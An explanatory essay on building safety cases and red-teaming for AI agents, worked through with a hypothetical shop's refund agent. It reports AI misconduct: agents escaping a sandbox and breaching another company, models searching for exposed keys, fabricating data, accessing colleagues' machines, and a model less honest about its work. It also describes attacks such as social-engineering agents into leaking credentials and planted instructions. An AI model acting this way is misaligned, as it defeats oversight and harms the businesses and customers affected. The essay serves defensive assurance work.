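Another group at York, which also includes Habli, had proposed an alternative in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The group calls for a case about the whole system in its setting, including the people and organizations around the model. At the shop, such a case would cover the staff who take over difficult refunds and whether enough of them work on Saturdays.

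Part of what the York researchers criticize was deliberate. Goemans and colleagues did not think anyone could yet produce a complete safety case for a frontier system, and offered their template as one building block. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to depart from older practice. Engineers specify what an aircraft control system should do before they build it, but developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds on someone else's model may not control when the model changes, so the shop could complete its safety case and have a different model a few days later.

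Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and developed reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, with patterns for recurring problems in AI. One such problem is the lack of a correct answer to test against. Developers then often try to show that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues point out that many of these baselines never had formal certification. If the shop's human clerks sent one reply in 500 to the wrong person, an agent that did the same would pass, though customers might reasonably expect better.

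The two groups' views are closer than the dispute suggests. Both want developers to update safety cases as systems change, and Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for frontier AI. Neither group has shown that its approach leads to better decisions. The York paper's worked example takes its evidence from published research, not from developing an actual product. Lee and colleagues ran a more practical trial by applying their templates to a government system for evaluating tenders, but this is only a single case. Templates also carry the risk that a developer can fill in every box without thinking hard about the system.

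Some alignment researchers would rather not use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined it from outside the company. The argument had two premises:

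- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, the ability to reason about itself and its surroundings.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the reviewers closely examined the premises and the meaning of the terms. Six people each spent about a day a week on this for three months. They tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' natural tendency to look for confirmation.

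They found that the case did not define "severe harm", so they had to adopt their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The case also did not make clear whether it covered only the model or also its harness, memory and tools. It was meant for "internal deployment", which could have referred to Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. These omissions would be particularly serious for an agent, because its risks depend on these details.

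The first premise relied on the idea that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found little support for this beyond a short paragraph, and offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Both incidents happened without any stealth, through access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls.

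The counterexamples are less decisive than they appear. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents, while Google DeepMind's safety case concerned deliberate harm. But they show that one accepted change can cause enormous damage before anyone reacts, so a scheming model with the right access might need much less stealth than the premise requires.

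For the second premise, Google DeepMind relied on tests of the model's behaviour. Barrett and colleagues judged that these tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on the tasks in question, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. The company had not ruled out sandbagging, and the reviewers argue that behavioural tests of a model whose inner workings are unknown cannot justify such a high-stakes decision on their own. The conclusion may also soon stop holding, because situational awareness makes an AI product more useful, which gives the developer a commercial reason to build the ability it is trying to prove the model lacks.

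None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, and some of them had never worked on a safety case before. They were unsure whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

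The review still gives good reason to have outsiders check a safety case. The review team noticed many of the problems on a first reading, before beginning its detailed analysis. People inside a company may not notice an undefined term because they already know what they mean by it. They may be even less likely to question an assumption that all their colleagues share, such as that the company's oversight works. Outsiders can question these things only if the developer lets them see the case, as Google DeepMind did by publishing it. At the shop, the engineer who sent the payment service 500 refund requests one at a time probably won't be the one to think of sending two at once.

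## A safety case for one agent, premise by premise

The shop's safety case needs a top claim that could turn out to be false, and "the agent is safe" is too vague. The owner might claim that the support agent, connected as specified, will cost the shop less than $25 a day on average in refunds the shop did not owe. This figure, like all the others for the shop, is invented. The harm from disclosing a customer's address has no obvious dollar value, so the owner adds a separate limit of one such disclosure a year.

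Six premises would together support the claim:

1. The shop has found the relevant hazards.
2. The agent's permissions exclude the worst actions.
3. The agent cannot acquire privileges beyond those granted.
4. Within its permissions, the agent seldom acts harmfully.
5. Staff or software detect the remaining harm and reverse it in time.
6. The configuration that the shop tested is the one it connects.

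Premise 3 is the non-acquisition claim. It covers rights that the agent uses but does not hold, for example when it gets a more privileged program to make a payment.

Much of the writing on safety cases is not aimed at businesses like the shop. Buhl and colleagues address developers of frontier models and expressly exclude companies that build products on them. The shop cannot inspect or change the model's training, but it controls the payment service, the tools and the credentials, so its best evidence is for premises 2 and 3.

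### The arithmetic of a wrong refund

Suppose that 10 of the day's 10,000 tickets are hostile. Each has a 1% chance of misleading the agent into paying a refund, the payment service caps the refund at $50, and the shop recovers half of what it loses. The expected loss is

10 × 0.01 × $50 × 0.5 = $2.50 a day.

The shop would lose about $900 a year, which is a tenth of the limit. It would lose nothing on most days and a net $25 about once every ten days.

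Every number in the calculation depends on at least one premise. The shop can count hostile tickets only if it knows what kinds of attack to expect (premise 1). The 1% chance depends on how the agent behaves (premise 4), and the recovered half depends on detection (premise 5). The $50 cap holds only if the agent has the right permissions (premise 2) and cannot get others (premise 3). All of these numbers come from the tested configuration, so they also depend on premise 6.

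Some mistakes in these numbers would do little damage. If the shop recovered nothing, the loss would only double, to $5. But if premise 3 is false, the $50 cap no longer applies. Suppose that a misled agent sometimes obtains a staff credential with no refund limit and pays out $20,000 before anyone notices. If this happened in one out of ten successful attacks, the expected loss would be

10 × 0.01 × (0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $20,000) × 0.5 = $102.25 a day.

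Nearly 98% of this comes from the rare case. To stay under $25, the shop would have to show that fewer than one successful attack in 44 ends with the staff credential. It expects one successful attack every ten days, so 44 of them would take more than a year. The shop could go several months without incident and still learn almost nothing about premise 3.

### Hazards that nobody listed

The hazard analysis is the main evidence for premise 1. The shop can add records of its human clerks' mistakes and findings from red-teamers who were free to look for any kind of failure.

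The obvious defeater is a hazard that nobody thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When a limited group of employees began using it, they saw failures that existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. An organization with far fewer testers should expect its own tests to miss failures too.

The best reply is to concede that the list is incomplete and connect the agent gradually. For a month, the agent could draft refunds and replies for clerks to approve, and then it could handle 100 tickets a day alone. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tickets would show up about every ten days and affect one customer each time. The shop could then turn each fault it finds into a test. OpenAI did this with its own incidents and, by its own account, better results on the new tests led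 to safer behaviour in actual use.

Connecting the agent gradually mostly reveals common faults. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tickets would take nearly three years to appear at 100 tickets a day, but would appear every ten days at full volume.

### What the permissions can rule out

To support premise 2, the shop can list the agent's credentials, the rules in the payment service and the results of trying to break those rules. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, uses the term "gate" for a check that can refuse a tool call before the call runs. A gate can guarantee that a forbidden call never goes through, whereas a test score only covers the calls that testers tried. The guarantee holds only if every relevant call passes through the gate and the gate checks the same state that the system then acts on. Two simultaneous $40 refunds on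 one order could violate the second condition.

The $50 cap has a less obvious flaw. The payment service adds up refunds by order, but a customer may have many orders. If a hostile customer with 12 old orders could get $50 on each from one ticket, the expected loss would rise from $2.50 to $30 a day. This would exceed the limit even though the agent has acquired nothing. The payment service can prevent this by accepting refunds for only one order per ticket.

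A gate can refuse a call but cannot make one happen, so no gate can ensure that every unsettled claim reaches staff the same day. A gate also relies on records. Huang's example is a telephone company's rule against restoring a line after its contract has ended. The gate can enforce this rule only if the record shows that the contract has ended. If the record is out of date, the gate will let the agent restore the line. The shop would have the same problem if a customer's bank had already returned her money and nobody had updated the order.

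The limit on disclosed addresses depends heavily on premise 2. The agent answers 3.65 million tickets a year, and the shop could not realistically run enough tests to show that at most one reply will contain an address. It can instead have software compare each reply with the order record and block any that contain the delivery address. The software would still miss a reply that described the address in other words, such as one saying the lamp was at "the flat above the bakery on Mill Street".

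### Rights that nobody granted

For premise 3, the shop can list every system and credential the agent can reach and have red-teamers try to extend its rights. The defeater is a route nobody knew existed. In the July 2026 incident, for example, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in its software.

Those agents had hacking assignments, but agents with ordinary work may also look for access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* relays a report by the news site Axios that a model searched public code repositories for exposed keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and made up earnings data when it couldn't get the information it needed.

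The shop can respond by limiting what the agent could acquire. The agent needs no code runner or open web access, and staff credentials can stay on a separate system. The agent's own credential can expire when it finishes a ticket. These measures remove many routes, including the one to the $20,000 loss if the agent really cannot reach the credential that route requires. They do not rule out every route, because the payment service and the connectors contain software that the shop did not write and cannot fully inspect.

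### Harm within the permissions

Premise 4 is the one that red-teaming supports most directly. Roughly 300 independent hostile test tickets without a failure would support a bound of 1% with 95% confidence. But a figure of 1% could describe two very different agents. One fails at random on 1% of attempts, whatever the wording. The other always fails on 1% of wordings and never on the rest. An attacker who finds a wording that works on the second agent can send it again. Ten copies a day would cost the shop

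10 × 1 × $50 × 0.5 = $250 a day,

a hundred times the original estimate. The shop can find out which kind of agent it has by repeating each test ticket several times. If some wordings work reliably, the 1% figure holds only until an attacker discovers one, and the shop has to rely on spotting the repeated claims.

The calculation also leaves out the 9,990 honest tickets. If the agent wrongly paid $50 on one honest ticket in 10,000, it would make about one such mistake a day. With half the money recovered, these mistakes alone would cost nearly $25 a day and use up the whole limit. The shop would need about 30,000 clean test tickets to support an error rate that low.

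Testers also have to recognize an agent's mistakes. Huang reanalysed 456 recorded runs of telephone support agents from a public benchmark. The benchmark scores each run by its outcome, and 231 runs failed. Adding a program that checked each run against the company's written rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391, and two further checks raised it to 407. In one run that the benchmark had scored as a success, the agent read that a line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway. In another, an agent read twice that a customer had mobile data left, told him so, and then sold him more on the grounds that he had run out.

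An agent can be flagged without having done harm, since it can take the right action for poor reasons. The other 49 runs may not have gone well either, and Huang says explicitly that they are not evidence of compliance. The shop should therefore have testers read some of the runs in which the refund was correct.

### Detecting harm and stopping it

To test premise 5, a manager could plant 20 wrong refunds among the day's payments without telling the staff, then record how many they find, how long they take and how much money they get back. Until the shop has run a test like this, it has no basis for assuming that it will recover half its losses.

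OpenAI ran an exercise of this kind on the July incident, in which its agents escaped and later broke into Hugging Face's systems. It replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitoring switched on. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene.

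This is good evidence that the new monitoring can detect the July incident. It is weaker evidence that it would detect the next one, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after July, knowing what had happened. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article in Spanish, notes that nobody has published an independent validation. It also reports that OpenAI's monitors for such behaviour were not active during the July tests, so the replay shows what they might have caught if they had been. Because a recording cannot react, the replay cannot show how the agents would have responded to an intervention, or whether staff would have intervened.

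There is reason to doubt that they would have. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May, before the July incident, that models under test had reached the open internet. The company later conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

A real incident in September damages premise 5 more than anything in the replay. A model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the training run then continued for two and a half hours. It had failed to stop automatically, and there was confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Yet OpenAI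 had set a time limit for such decisions in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff were to pause the activity after a likely breach of a critical security boundary unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

With a similar delay of two and a half hours, a fault that paid $50 on every ticket would cost the shop about $52,000.

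OpenAI later responded with a system called Control Room, which it announced on 9 November. Before a research job can get any output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once someone orders a job to stop, its access to model output ends within 35 seconds. This deals with jobs that fail to stop when ordered to, but the 35 seconds do not include the time people or monitors take to decide to stop a job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has released no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system.

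The shop can stop its agent's refunds by revoking the payment credential. To avoid repeating September's confusion, it should let anyone on shift do this without asking a manager. It would also have to warn any customer who had already received a fraudster's link from the agent.

Monitoring results also depend on how a developer grades the misses. In an earlier replay of incidents from internal use, OpenAI found that new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and it judged all the missed ones low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model logged in to other running machines under its user's name and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach machines belonging to other employees. The rating may fairly describe the damage, but an agent's attempt to get into other people's machines is also evidence against premise 3, and the shop would want to know about it.

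### Is it still the same agent?

The shop can only partly guarantee premise 6. It records the exact model version, instructions, tools and permissions that it tested, and the harness won't start if any of them differs. But the configuration also includes the environment, and Huang counts the users and the mix of tasks as part of that, which the shop can't hold fixed. In December, it may get thousands of tickets from people who received a lamp as a present and have no order number.

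OpenAI's July post recommends tests that match both the mix and the length of runs in real use. If the shop's testers started each ticket with an empty context, but the working agent handles a whole morning's tickets in a single context, they tested a different configuration from the one in use.

A newer model can also be less safe than the one it replaces. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems in internal testing. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with the company's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission. She also said it at times used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe. A shop that automatically switched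 to the newest model could lose its evidence for premise 4. It should keep the old version until it has repeated the tests on the new one, and disconnect the agent if its supplier withdraws the old version before then.

### When safeguards fail together

With several safeguards in place, it is tempting to multiply their failure rates. Suppose the shop has three checks against fraudsters' links: a filter on incoming tickets, a filter on outgoing replies, and a monitor that holds suspicious conversations for staff. Each misses 10% of the links. If the misses were independent, all three checks would miss a link with probability

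0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If all ten hostile tickets a day contained such a link and the agent always repeated it, one would get through every 100 days.

Now suppose that all three checks run on one server, which is down 5% of the time, and that tickets pass unchecked when it is down. Each check still misses 10% of links overall, so it must miss about 5.3% when the server is working. The chance that all three miss a link is then

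0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05.

One link would now get through every two days, 50 times as often as before. Testing each check separately would not reveal the difference, because its miss rate is 10% in both cases.

Without evidence of independence, the shop can say only that the combined miss rate is no higher than that of its best check, which is 10%. To justify a lower figure, it has to run the same test tickets through all three checks together, under realistic conditions, and count the links that get through. It can also remove shared causes of failure. Control Room is designed to refuse all requests if it stops working, and the shop could likewise hold its tickets until the server is back.

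Huang's telephone runs contain a measured example of dependence between checks. One added check, a monitor that raises an alarm partway through a run, agreed with the benchmark's verdict of failure on 161 runs, whereas two independent checks would have agreed on about 93. Huang attributes the excess to shared labels, which meant the two were partly measuring the same thing. Together they also left about 200 runs unflagged, compared with about 135 if they had been independent.

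Safeguards can fail together because of a single decision as well as a shared server. Metz and Stone report that OpenAI had disabled its usual safeguards for the July tests to see how far the models could go, and had intended the sandbox to contain them. Because the company trusted the sandbox, its usual safeguards were off when the sandbox failed.

The six premises can fail together. An agent that gained administrator rights might be able to change its own configuration and the records staff use to find mistakes. Premises 5 and 6 would then fail along with premise 3, so the shop cannot count its detection rate as a separate protection against that case.

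### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI published guidance on 29 September 2026 for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. The guidance covers only this stage, not the use of the finished model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the company treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI said such cases were hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

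OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, follows a model from research through use by employees to public release. The measures in the two documents correspond to the shop's premises roughly as follows:

| Premise | September guidance, training only | November account, all stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazards found | Red-team every service the model could touch | Safety review before each new stage |
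| 2. Worst actions excluded | Stronger sandboxes and network boundaries | Restricted privileges, and no live internet during training |
| 3. No other privileges | Attack the sandboxes with models taken from training | Teams of the strongest models try to get out |
| 4. Seldom harmful | Remove rewards for cheating from training | Tests of alignment, meaning whether the model acts as intended |
| 5. Detected in time | Live alerts, automatic pauses, tamper-proof records | Monitoring of all internal uses with tools |
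| 6. Same configuration | Track whether models recognize that they are in a test | New evaluation of model and safeguards at each stage |

According to the November account, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it cannot yet be confident in the model's alignment. Once people start using the model for practical work, it needs broader access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post, mentions the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. In the shop's terms, it relies less on premises 2 and 3 and more on premise 4 just as the model gains access to things it could damage.

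OpenAI has little choice about this if it wants to sell a general-purpose assistant, which is of little use without access to its user's files. But alignment is hard to establish by testing, as shown by the failures that employees discovered in the long-running model. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because internal tests found the problem before release. The shop has an easier task because its agent needs only four tools. The shop can therefore keep the permissions narrow after connection and rely less on the model's good conduct.

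Neither document is a safety case for a particular system. OpenAI writes such cases, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model works as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The company does not appear to have published any in full. Anthropic has published sketches of the arguments it might use, and says a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is public, but it concerns scheming, not what happens when a business gives the model a refund tool.

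OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, assessed its safety systems from inside the company and saw more than the public has. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. A shop that used an OpenAI model would therefore have to take part of the evidence for premise 4 on trust, or replace it with its own tests.

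## What a rule of red-teaming before connection would require

Several premises of the shop's safety case rest on tests, which are most useful while the payment service is still a stand-in. A rule of "red-team first, connect afterwards" would forbid anyone to connect an agent to a real system until testers had tried to make that exact configuration fail and the results had met conditions set in advance. Approval would cover only that configuration.

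Ziv Karliner, co-founder of the security company Pillar Security, proposes something close to this rule in an SC Media column about the July incident at OpenAI. He wants teams to test an agent before giving it access to systems, credentials or sensitive data, and to repeat the relevant tests when models, tools, integrations or permissions change materially. Deployment and every later extension would depend on evidence from the tests. Karliner has a commercial interest in more testing, but his argument doesn't depend on it. A rule would have to specify what counts as a material change and who does the testing, which a column can leave open.

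### How the rule differs from familiar tests

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks so that people can compare the scores. It can help the shop choose a model, but the tasks don't include the shop's payment service and don't change in response to the agent. By contrast, a red-teamer who sees the agent reject a false complaint rewrites the complaint and tries again.

In an ordinary penetration test, testers look for ways to break into a computer system. They might attack the payment service for a week and find it secure. They would have no reason to check whether an agent pays two $40 refunds for one coffee grinder, because that mistake doesn't involve breaking into anything.

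A staged release starts with a few customers so that a fault can't hurt many, but without earlier tests, those few customers will discover the faults. The rule can apply within a staged release, because each time the agent gains more access, that is a new connection and needs its own test.

### What counts as a new connection

A new tool or a broader credential clearly makes a new connection. A change in what happens to the agent's output also makes one, but is easier to overlook. Suppose the shop's accounting software starts reading the replies sent to customers and issues a voucher whenever one contains the words "we have credited your account". The agent can now give away money through its reply tool, even though nobody has changed the agent itself.

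Karliner's colleagues presented seven cases in which restricted coding agents got past their sandboxes through trusted software outside them. Karliner concludes that the security boundary must include every system that can "receive, trust, or act on the agent's output". NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a summary of six months of work by its red team, similarly warns that an agent without any tool for running commands may still be able to write a command into a configuration file, and another program may later run it. The rule should therefore apply whenever a real system starts acting on something the agent produces.

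The rule should also apply when a supplier rewords a tool's description. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber security agency (the Australian Signals Directorate) and its foreign partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They recommend a standard format for descriptions, without persuasive language, and an approved list of tools and versions. The shop could treat anything not on its list, including a new version of a listed tool, as a new connection.

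### Whom the testers should imitate

The testers should play a hostile customer, plant instructions in what the agent reads, and prevent the agent from finishing an honest task.

NVIDIA's experience suggests that a tester playing the hostile customer should start with simple lies. Its testers often told agents that they were "debugging" or were administrators, and the agents regularly complied. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its machine. When a direct request failed, the testers could often get an agent to reveal passwords and keys in small steps. The shop's test therefore needs to allow several messages per ticket. A tester might complain about a lamp, thank the agent for its help, mention that he works on the refund tool, and only then ask for a demonstration on a sample order.

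Planted instructions can arrive through text that the shop treats as its own. The order record, for example, contains a delivery note that the customer typed, such as "leave it with the neighbour". A test that planted instructions only in tickets would miss that route.

Testers can simulate a blocked task without an attacker by making the payment service reject a refund, respond too slowly, or report an error after it has paid. In the last case, an agent that sensibly tries again will pay the refund twice.

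The shop will also run many copies of its agent at once, and two of them may receive tickets about the same order. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that testing agents one at a time can miss what they can do together. Its example is the July incident, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The shop's agents have much less information to exchange, but two of them could still send the simultaneous refunds that break the limit.

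### What the testers need

Testers who can see the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and logs will find more faults in a week than testers who can only write tickets. Testers should also be able to switch off individual safeguards. Testing with the filter on incoming tickets shows which attacks get through now, while testing without it shows what happens once an attacker has found a way past it. Similarly, the safety chapter of the European Union's code for the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), generally requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, as well as the version on the market.

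The rule should set a minimum effort, because a test done with little effort can easily produce a clean result. ASD recommends drawing many responses to the same prompt to bring out behaviour that appears only occasionally. A short test can also make a slow attack look impossible. When strict network controls forced NVIDIA's testers to work entirely through the agent, they had to restart sessions after refusals and get around output filters. This slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable, but a fraudster may have more time than a tester with a deadline.

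The engineer who wrote the agent's instructions can help the testers but should not grade the results. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, describes an extreme case in which an agent writes a software patch, generates the tests for it, summarizes the results and certifies that they are sufficient. He calls this "a polished form of self-attestation". The shop would come close to this case if one model answered the test tickets, wrote the hostile ones and judged the replies.

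### Pass conditions, failures and expiry

The shop should write down its pass conditions before the first test, because once the owner has announced a launch date, it will be easier to dismiss two leaked addresses in 300 tickets as special cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, also sets performance levels in advance to indicate when a model may have reached a new level of risk. The European code also requires a safety margin in case tests don't bring out a model's full abilities or someone gets around the safeguards.

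The conditions have to cover honest tickets, or an agent that does nothing will pass. They should also specify what has to stop a bad refund. The safeguard NVIDIA's team saw most often was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first. The team defeated such safeguards on multiple systems. A condition about the refund limit should therefore require the payment service to reject any refund over the limit, however well the agent behaved in the test.

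After a failure, the agent stays disconnected while someone finds the cause. The testers then repeat the whole set of tests with new attacks, since a fix may block only the wording that exposed the fault. The European code has a larger version of this procedure, in which a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then identify and assess the risks again.

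Repeating tests creates a problem of its own. If a bad agent has a 20% chance of passing by luck, its chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

The shop should therefore record every attempt and explain what changed between a failure and the pass that followed.

The approval should list the configuration, the number of tickets a day, the refund limits and an expiry date. Under the European code, a developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The shop can do the same in one sentence, such as "This approval ends if the model, a tool, a description or a credential changes."

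### Taking the support agent through the steps

The shop can widen the agent's access in five steps, and each condition must hold before the agent moves to the next step. The figures are invented.

| Step | What the agent can reach | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | A program that returns made-up records and pretends to pay | No wrong refund request, disclosed address or unapproved link on 300 hostile tickets; at least 95% of owed refunds requested on 1,000 honest ones |
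| Replicas | Copies of the real software, with fictional customers and worthless credentials | The payment service rejects every refund over the limit, including simultaneous ones; a stop order ends all activity |
| Live read access | Real tickets and order records, for 1,000 tickets a day; clerks approve every refund and reply | No wrong refund, disclosed address or unapproved link in 30,000 drafts |
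| Capped write access | Real refunds and replies on 100 tickets a day, with total refunds of at most $500 a day | No rule broken in 30 days; staff recover at least half the money from 20 wrong refunds planted by a manager |
| Full access | 10,000 tickets a day | To keep the approval: average losses under $25 a day and at most one disclosed address a year |

With simulated tools, the shop can do thousands of runs overnight, but it sees only what the agent requests. The replicas show what the real software would do with those requests, and they must have no route to the real systems. The second step is also a good time for what Homeland Security News Wire calls a "stand-down drill". The shop orders the agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and are no longer doing anything, without relying on the agents' own messages that they have stopped.

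Live read access is the first real connection, so the rule requires the earlier tests to be complete by then. Reading 1,000 drafts at a minute each takes nearly 17 hours, or about two working days for one clerk. The clerks would have had to answer those tickets anyway, so the review adds little work. By the third week they may be approving drafts without reading them, so the shop should include a few deliberately wrong drafts to check that they are still reading.

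At this step, the shop learns much more about honest customers than about hostile ones. If 1 in 1,000 tickets is hostile, 30,000 tickets include about 30 hostile ones, a tenth of the number that the testers wrote for the first step. A month without incidents among real customers therefore can't replace the hostile tests.

With capped write access, a weekend-long fault can cost at most $1,000 in refunds. Without the daily total, 100 refunds of $50 a day would come to $10,000 over the weekend. A cap can't limit the harm from replies in the same way, because a single fraudster's link can do serious harm, so the check on outgoing links has to work before this step begins. After this step, the shop can raise the volume tenfold at a time, to 1,000 tickets and then 10,000.

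### Which evidence survives a change

If every change sent the agent back to the first step, the shop would spend much of the year testing, so it would like to keep any evidence that is still valid. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) addresses the same problem for software that coding agents modify. The method starts from the properties that must hold after a change, then looks for the least resource-intensive set of existing evidence that still establishes them under explicit rules for combining evidence.

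Some conclusions need several pieces of evidence together. The shop's refund limit depends on two:

- *a*: the payment service rejects refunds that would take an order past $50.
- *b*: the agent can pay out money only through the payment service.
- *a* ∧ *b* ⇒ *c*: the agent's refunds on one order total at most $50.

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". If the shop adds a code runner, *a* is still true and all 500 tests of the payment service still pass. But *b* may now be false, because code might reach another system that can make payments. The shop has therefore lost its support for *c*.

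Goswami tested software that ignores such dependencies and treats each piece of evidence as sufficient by itself. In 135 of 267 artificial tasks, the software reported support for properties that did not follow from the evidence it had selected. Because Goswami built many of the tasks around joint requirements, this figure doesn't show how often people make the mistake.

Existing tests can also pass when a system fails a new requirement they weren't written to check. In one of Goswami's examples, a version of the video game Pong required at least 50% of the ball's speed to be horizontal. The measured share was 48.1%, yet all 21 existing tests passed. Similarly, if the shop let its agent issue vouchers, a perfect record on refunds would not show that the agent could handle vouchers correctly.

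Applied to the shop, this way of thinking gives roughly the following results:

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Direct tests of the payment service; the list of credentials | All tests of the agent's behaviour |
| Changed tool description | Direct tests of the payment service; the list of credentials | All tests involving that tool, and a sample of the others |
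| Wider credential | Tests of behaviour that the old limit did not affect | Tests of the new limit; tests in which the old limit stopped the agent; the estimate of losses |
| Added code runner | Tests of the payment service's own rules | Nearly everything else, starting with the list of systems the agent can reach |

Changing one tool's description also affects how the model uses the others, because it reads all the descriptions with every ticket. More attractive wording for the refund tool might lead the agent to refund customers who had only asked where their parcel was.

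Giving the agent a credential that allows more can invalidate the safety case even if the agent behaves as before. Suppose the shop raises the refund limit to $200. If the agent still wrongly paid the full amount on one honest ticket in 10,000, the expected loss from these mistakes would rise from nearly $25 a day to nearly $100. The shop would not need new red-teaming to see that the approval had lapsed.

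The table involves judgement that Goswami's method does not supply, so someone at the shop still has to notice that a code runner threatens *b*. Goswami took the required properties and the rules for combining evidence as given, and tried the method on small hand-built examples and artificial ones.

Evidence can also expire when nothing at the shop has changed. Dykstra lists newly discovered attack techniques, along with changes to models, prompts and dependencies, among the events that can invalidate a well-supported claim. This is one reason for an expiry date. He also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", in effect how long an organization takes to recognize that its evidence no longer applies. That time is close to zero if the harness compares every tool description with the approved text before each ticket, but if an engineer compares them once a month, the agent could answer 300,000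 tickets under a lapsed approval.

Dykstra advises narrowing an agent's authority as the evidence supporting it weakens. After a description changes, the shop could let the agent keep drafting replies while clerks took over the refunds. This is less disruptive than disconnecting the agent, so staff have less reason to pretend that a change was too small to count.

### Whether existing guidance and law require it

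None of the main guidance documents or laws on advanced AI requires a red-team test before each connection to an external tool. Some recommend most parts of such a rule, and those that are binding apply mainly to developers of the largest models.

ASD's guidance comes closest to such a rule for an organization like the shop. It recommends testing agents in sandboxes before deployment, running red-team exercises, widening access and autonomy in phases, and evaluating agents under changes in their tools, models and access. But these are recommendations, and they do not require an agent to pass a test before it is connected to each new tool. In July, the agency added that organizations should validate third-party tools and integrations before deployment, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

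Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under "validated deployment", an agent needs criteria for release, update and withdrawal that match its autonomy, its powers and the sensitivity of its work. Under "adversarial resilience", businesses that deploy agents test the security of their own tool integrations, including by simulating a compromised supplier. That second principle gives the shop roughly the same job as the rule would, but the principles have no legal force and set no minimum effort.

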